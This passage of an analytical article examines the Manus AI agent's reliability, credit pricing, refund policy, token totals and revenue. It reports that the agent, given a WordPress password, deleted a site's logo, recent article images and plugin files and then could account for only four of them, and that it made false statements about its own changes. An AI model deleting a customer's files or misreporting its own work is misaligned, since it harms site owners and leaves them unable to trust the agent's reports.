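Sessions also ended without warning, which the reviewer attributed to a full context. The unfinished work was lost, and the reviewer had to explain the project again. This is hard to reconcile with the "unlimited context" that Manus promoted for version 1.5, as DataFunTalk noted. Compaction and summarisation should have kept the context from filling up. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a full context or something else ended a session, so the cause is uncertain.

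Botcrawl, whose reviewer had been pleased with the dog website, later published a much angrier account. Botcrawl's owner had given Manus a WordPress password so it could inspect theme files and gather information for articles. The agent deleted the site's logo, the main images from the last 21 articles, and files belonging to a plugin the owner sold. When asked what had happened, it could account for only four files.

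These jobs were riskier than building a new app, which has nothing in it to damage. A reviewer can test the calculator in a few seconds, but someone who asks for changes to thousands of existing pages has to check that the agent changed the right ones and no others. The sandbox protected the user's computer, but not a website the agent had the password to.

The Rio Times listed 14 types of failure but not how many jobs the agent attempted, so its review can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The review shows that two of the complaints from the spring, crashes and false statements, continued into 2026. The false statements also mattered more by then, because the agent was describing its own changes to a customer's website.

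### What a task cost

Credits were the other main source of complaints. Manus' *What are credits?*, from the product's early months, gives three examples. The last column converts the credits to dollars at the launch price of 100 credits to the dollar.

| Task | Time | Credits | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of NBA players' scoring efficiency | 15 minutes | 200 | $2.00 |
| Wedding invitation web page | 25 minutes | 360 | $3.60 |
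| Web app showing daily events in the sky | 80 minutes | 900 | $9.00 |

The company chose these examples, and all three presumably went well, but the web app would still have used almost a quarter of the 3,900 monthly credits in the cheapest plan at launch. Ludditus (2025), a blogger who tried the service in May, complained that the free allowance of 300 credits a day was too small for larger tasks. That allowance covered the basketball chart but not the wedding page. With the extra 100 credits they could earn by rating an answer, users would have had just enough for the page the next day.

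Subscribers got more credits for their money by the end of the year. In October the smallest plan gave 1,900 credits for $19, although Dogra noted a temporary offer that doubled them. By 20 December, Manus's published credit rules listed 4,000 credits for $20, so a dollar bought about 200 credits at the time of the sale. One widely repeated complaint was that a task using 900 credits cost around $10. The Rio Times calculated that figure from the old allowance of 19,900 credits for $199. At the December rate, the same task would have cost $4.50.

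The amount was also hard to predict. Doubling the number of calls can more than triple the tokens, so one mistake could make a task use far more credits than a similar one the day before. A Reddit user quoted in *The Real Cost of Manus AI* reported losing 30% of a month's credits in one session. On a 4,000-credit plan, that would be 1,200 credits, which is only a third more than the company's own example of a complex task. The complaint is believable, but a collection of angry posts can't show how many customers had the same experience.

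In *Is there a way to check how many credits*, a help page that was online in May 2026, the company conceded that its agent could not judge or regulate its own use of credits. If the agent promised that a task would cost a certain amount, users were to treat the promise as a hallucination, meaning a statement the model had made up. The company said it was working on estimates, although other Manus documentation described them as already available on the dashboard. Users could see what each task had cost afterwards in a log in their account settings.

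### Paying for failed tasks

Users' reports conflicted with Manus's promise in December to give full refunds for its own technical faults. Flowith (2026), a competitor, reported in March that customers paid for the work the agent had done before a failure. An app that failed near the end could therefore cost almost as much as a finished one.

The promise and the reports may describe different stages of the same process, because customers had to ask for their credits back. According to Manus' *How can I apply for a credits refund?*, which was online in May 2026, they had to send a link to the conversation, and staff would review it before returning any credits. Unsatisfactory results could qualify, which went beyond the December promise, but problems that the company blamed on an unclear request did not. Since many requests to an agent are a little unclear, the company had a lot of discretion.

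Customers also had to notice the failure, and a table with six missing rows is harder to spot than a crash because it looks finished. The agent's admission of a bug was of little use in a dispute, because Manus told users not to treat such admissions as confirmation. The company published no figures on how many refunds customers requested or received.

### Tokens per virtual computer

The totals in the sale announcement, more than 147 trillion tokens and 80 million virtual computers, had already appeared in a post that Manus published on 17 December 2025. Dividing the first by the second gives an average:

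147,000,000,000,000 ÷ 80,000,000 ≈ 1.8 million tokens per virtual computer

This is far more text than any user typed or read, because the model reread its context at every step. The task in the earlier cost illustration would reach 1.8 million tokens after about 39 calls, and the company's average was 50 calls per task. These figures are close enough to suggest that the averages Ji gave in October were realistic.

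However, the two totals can't establish the size of a typical task, because they may not cover the same work. Manus did not say whether its token total included text read from the cache or tokens used in its plain chat mode, which needed no tools. The number of machines is also hard to interpret. A user who asked for several changes to a report could add millions of tokens without starting another machine, while returning to an old task might create a new machine if Manus had deleted the first.

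Wide Research could distort the average much more. The earlier example of 50 sub-agents researching 50 companies used 9.5 million tokens for a single request. That would average 190,000 tokens per machine if each sub-agent had its own, or 9.5 million if they all shared one. An average also doesn't show the difference between a quick question and a long project.

### What the revenue figures show

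In the same post, Manus reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which is normally the current month's subscription income multiplied by twelve. Including usage-based and other income, its run rate (the current pace projected over a full year) was more than $125 million, or about $10.4 million a month. The company had earned much less than $125 million by then, because it had been selling subscriptions for less than nine months and growing quickly.

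Manus did not announce how many people paid. At the December list prices, $100 million a year would require about 417,000 subscribers if all had the $20 plan, or about 42,000 if all had the $200 plan. Discounts would raise both numbers. Manus's sale announcement mentioned "millions of users worldwide", so most users probably did not pay.

The revenue is good evidence that many people found Manus worth trying at these prices, but weaker evidence that they were satisfied, because the company did not publish how many cancelled. It reported growth of more than 20% a month after version 1.5. Even if it had lost 15% of its subscription revenue to cancellations each month, it would still have grown 20% if new sales added 35%. Payment also does not show that the work was correct, since a customer may not discover a wrong figure until long after paying. Gartner's *Meta’s Manus Acquisition Reveals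 Why Prosumer-Built AI Agents Are Not Yet Ready* (2026) warned large companies not to treat this kind of commercial success as proof that an agent was ready for them.

The revenue figures also don't account for the cost of the models. If all 147 trillion tokens had been input tokens billed at Claude Sonnet's full price of $3 per million, Manus would have owed its suppliers $441 million, several times what it could have earned. At the cached price of $0.30, it would have owed $44 million. Manus also used other models and may have negotiated discounts, so neither amount is an estimate of what it paid. But the gap suggests that Manus could not have survived at those prices without caching.
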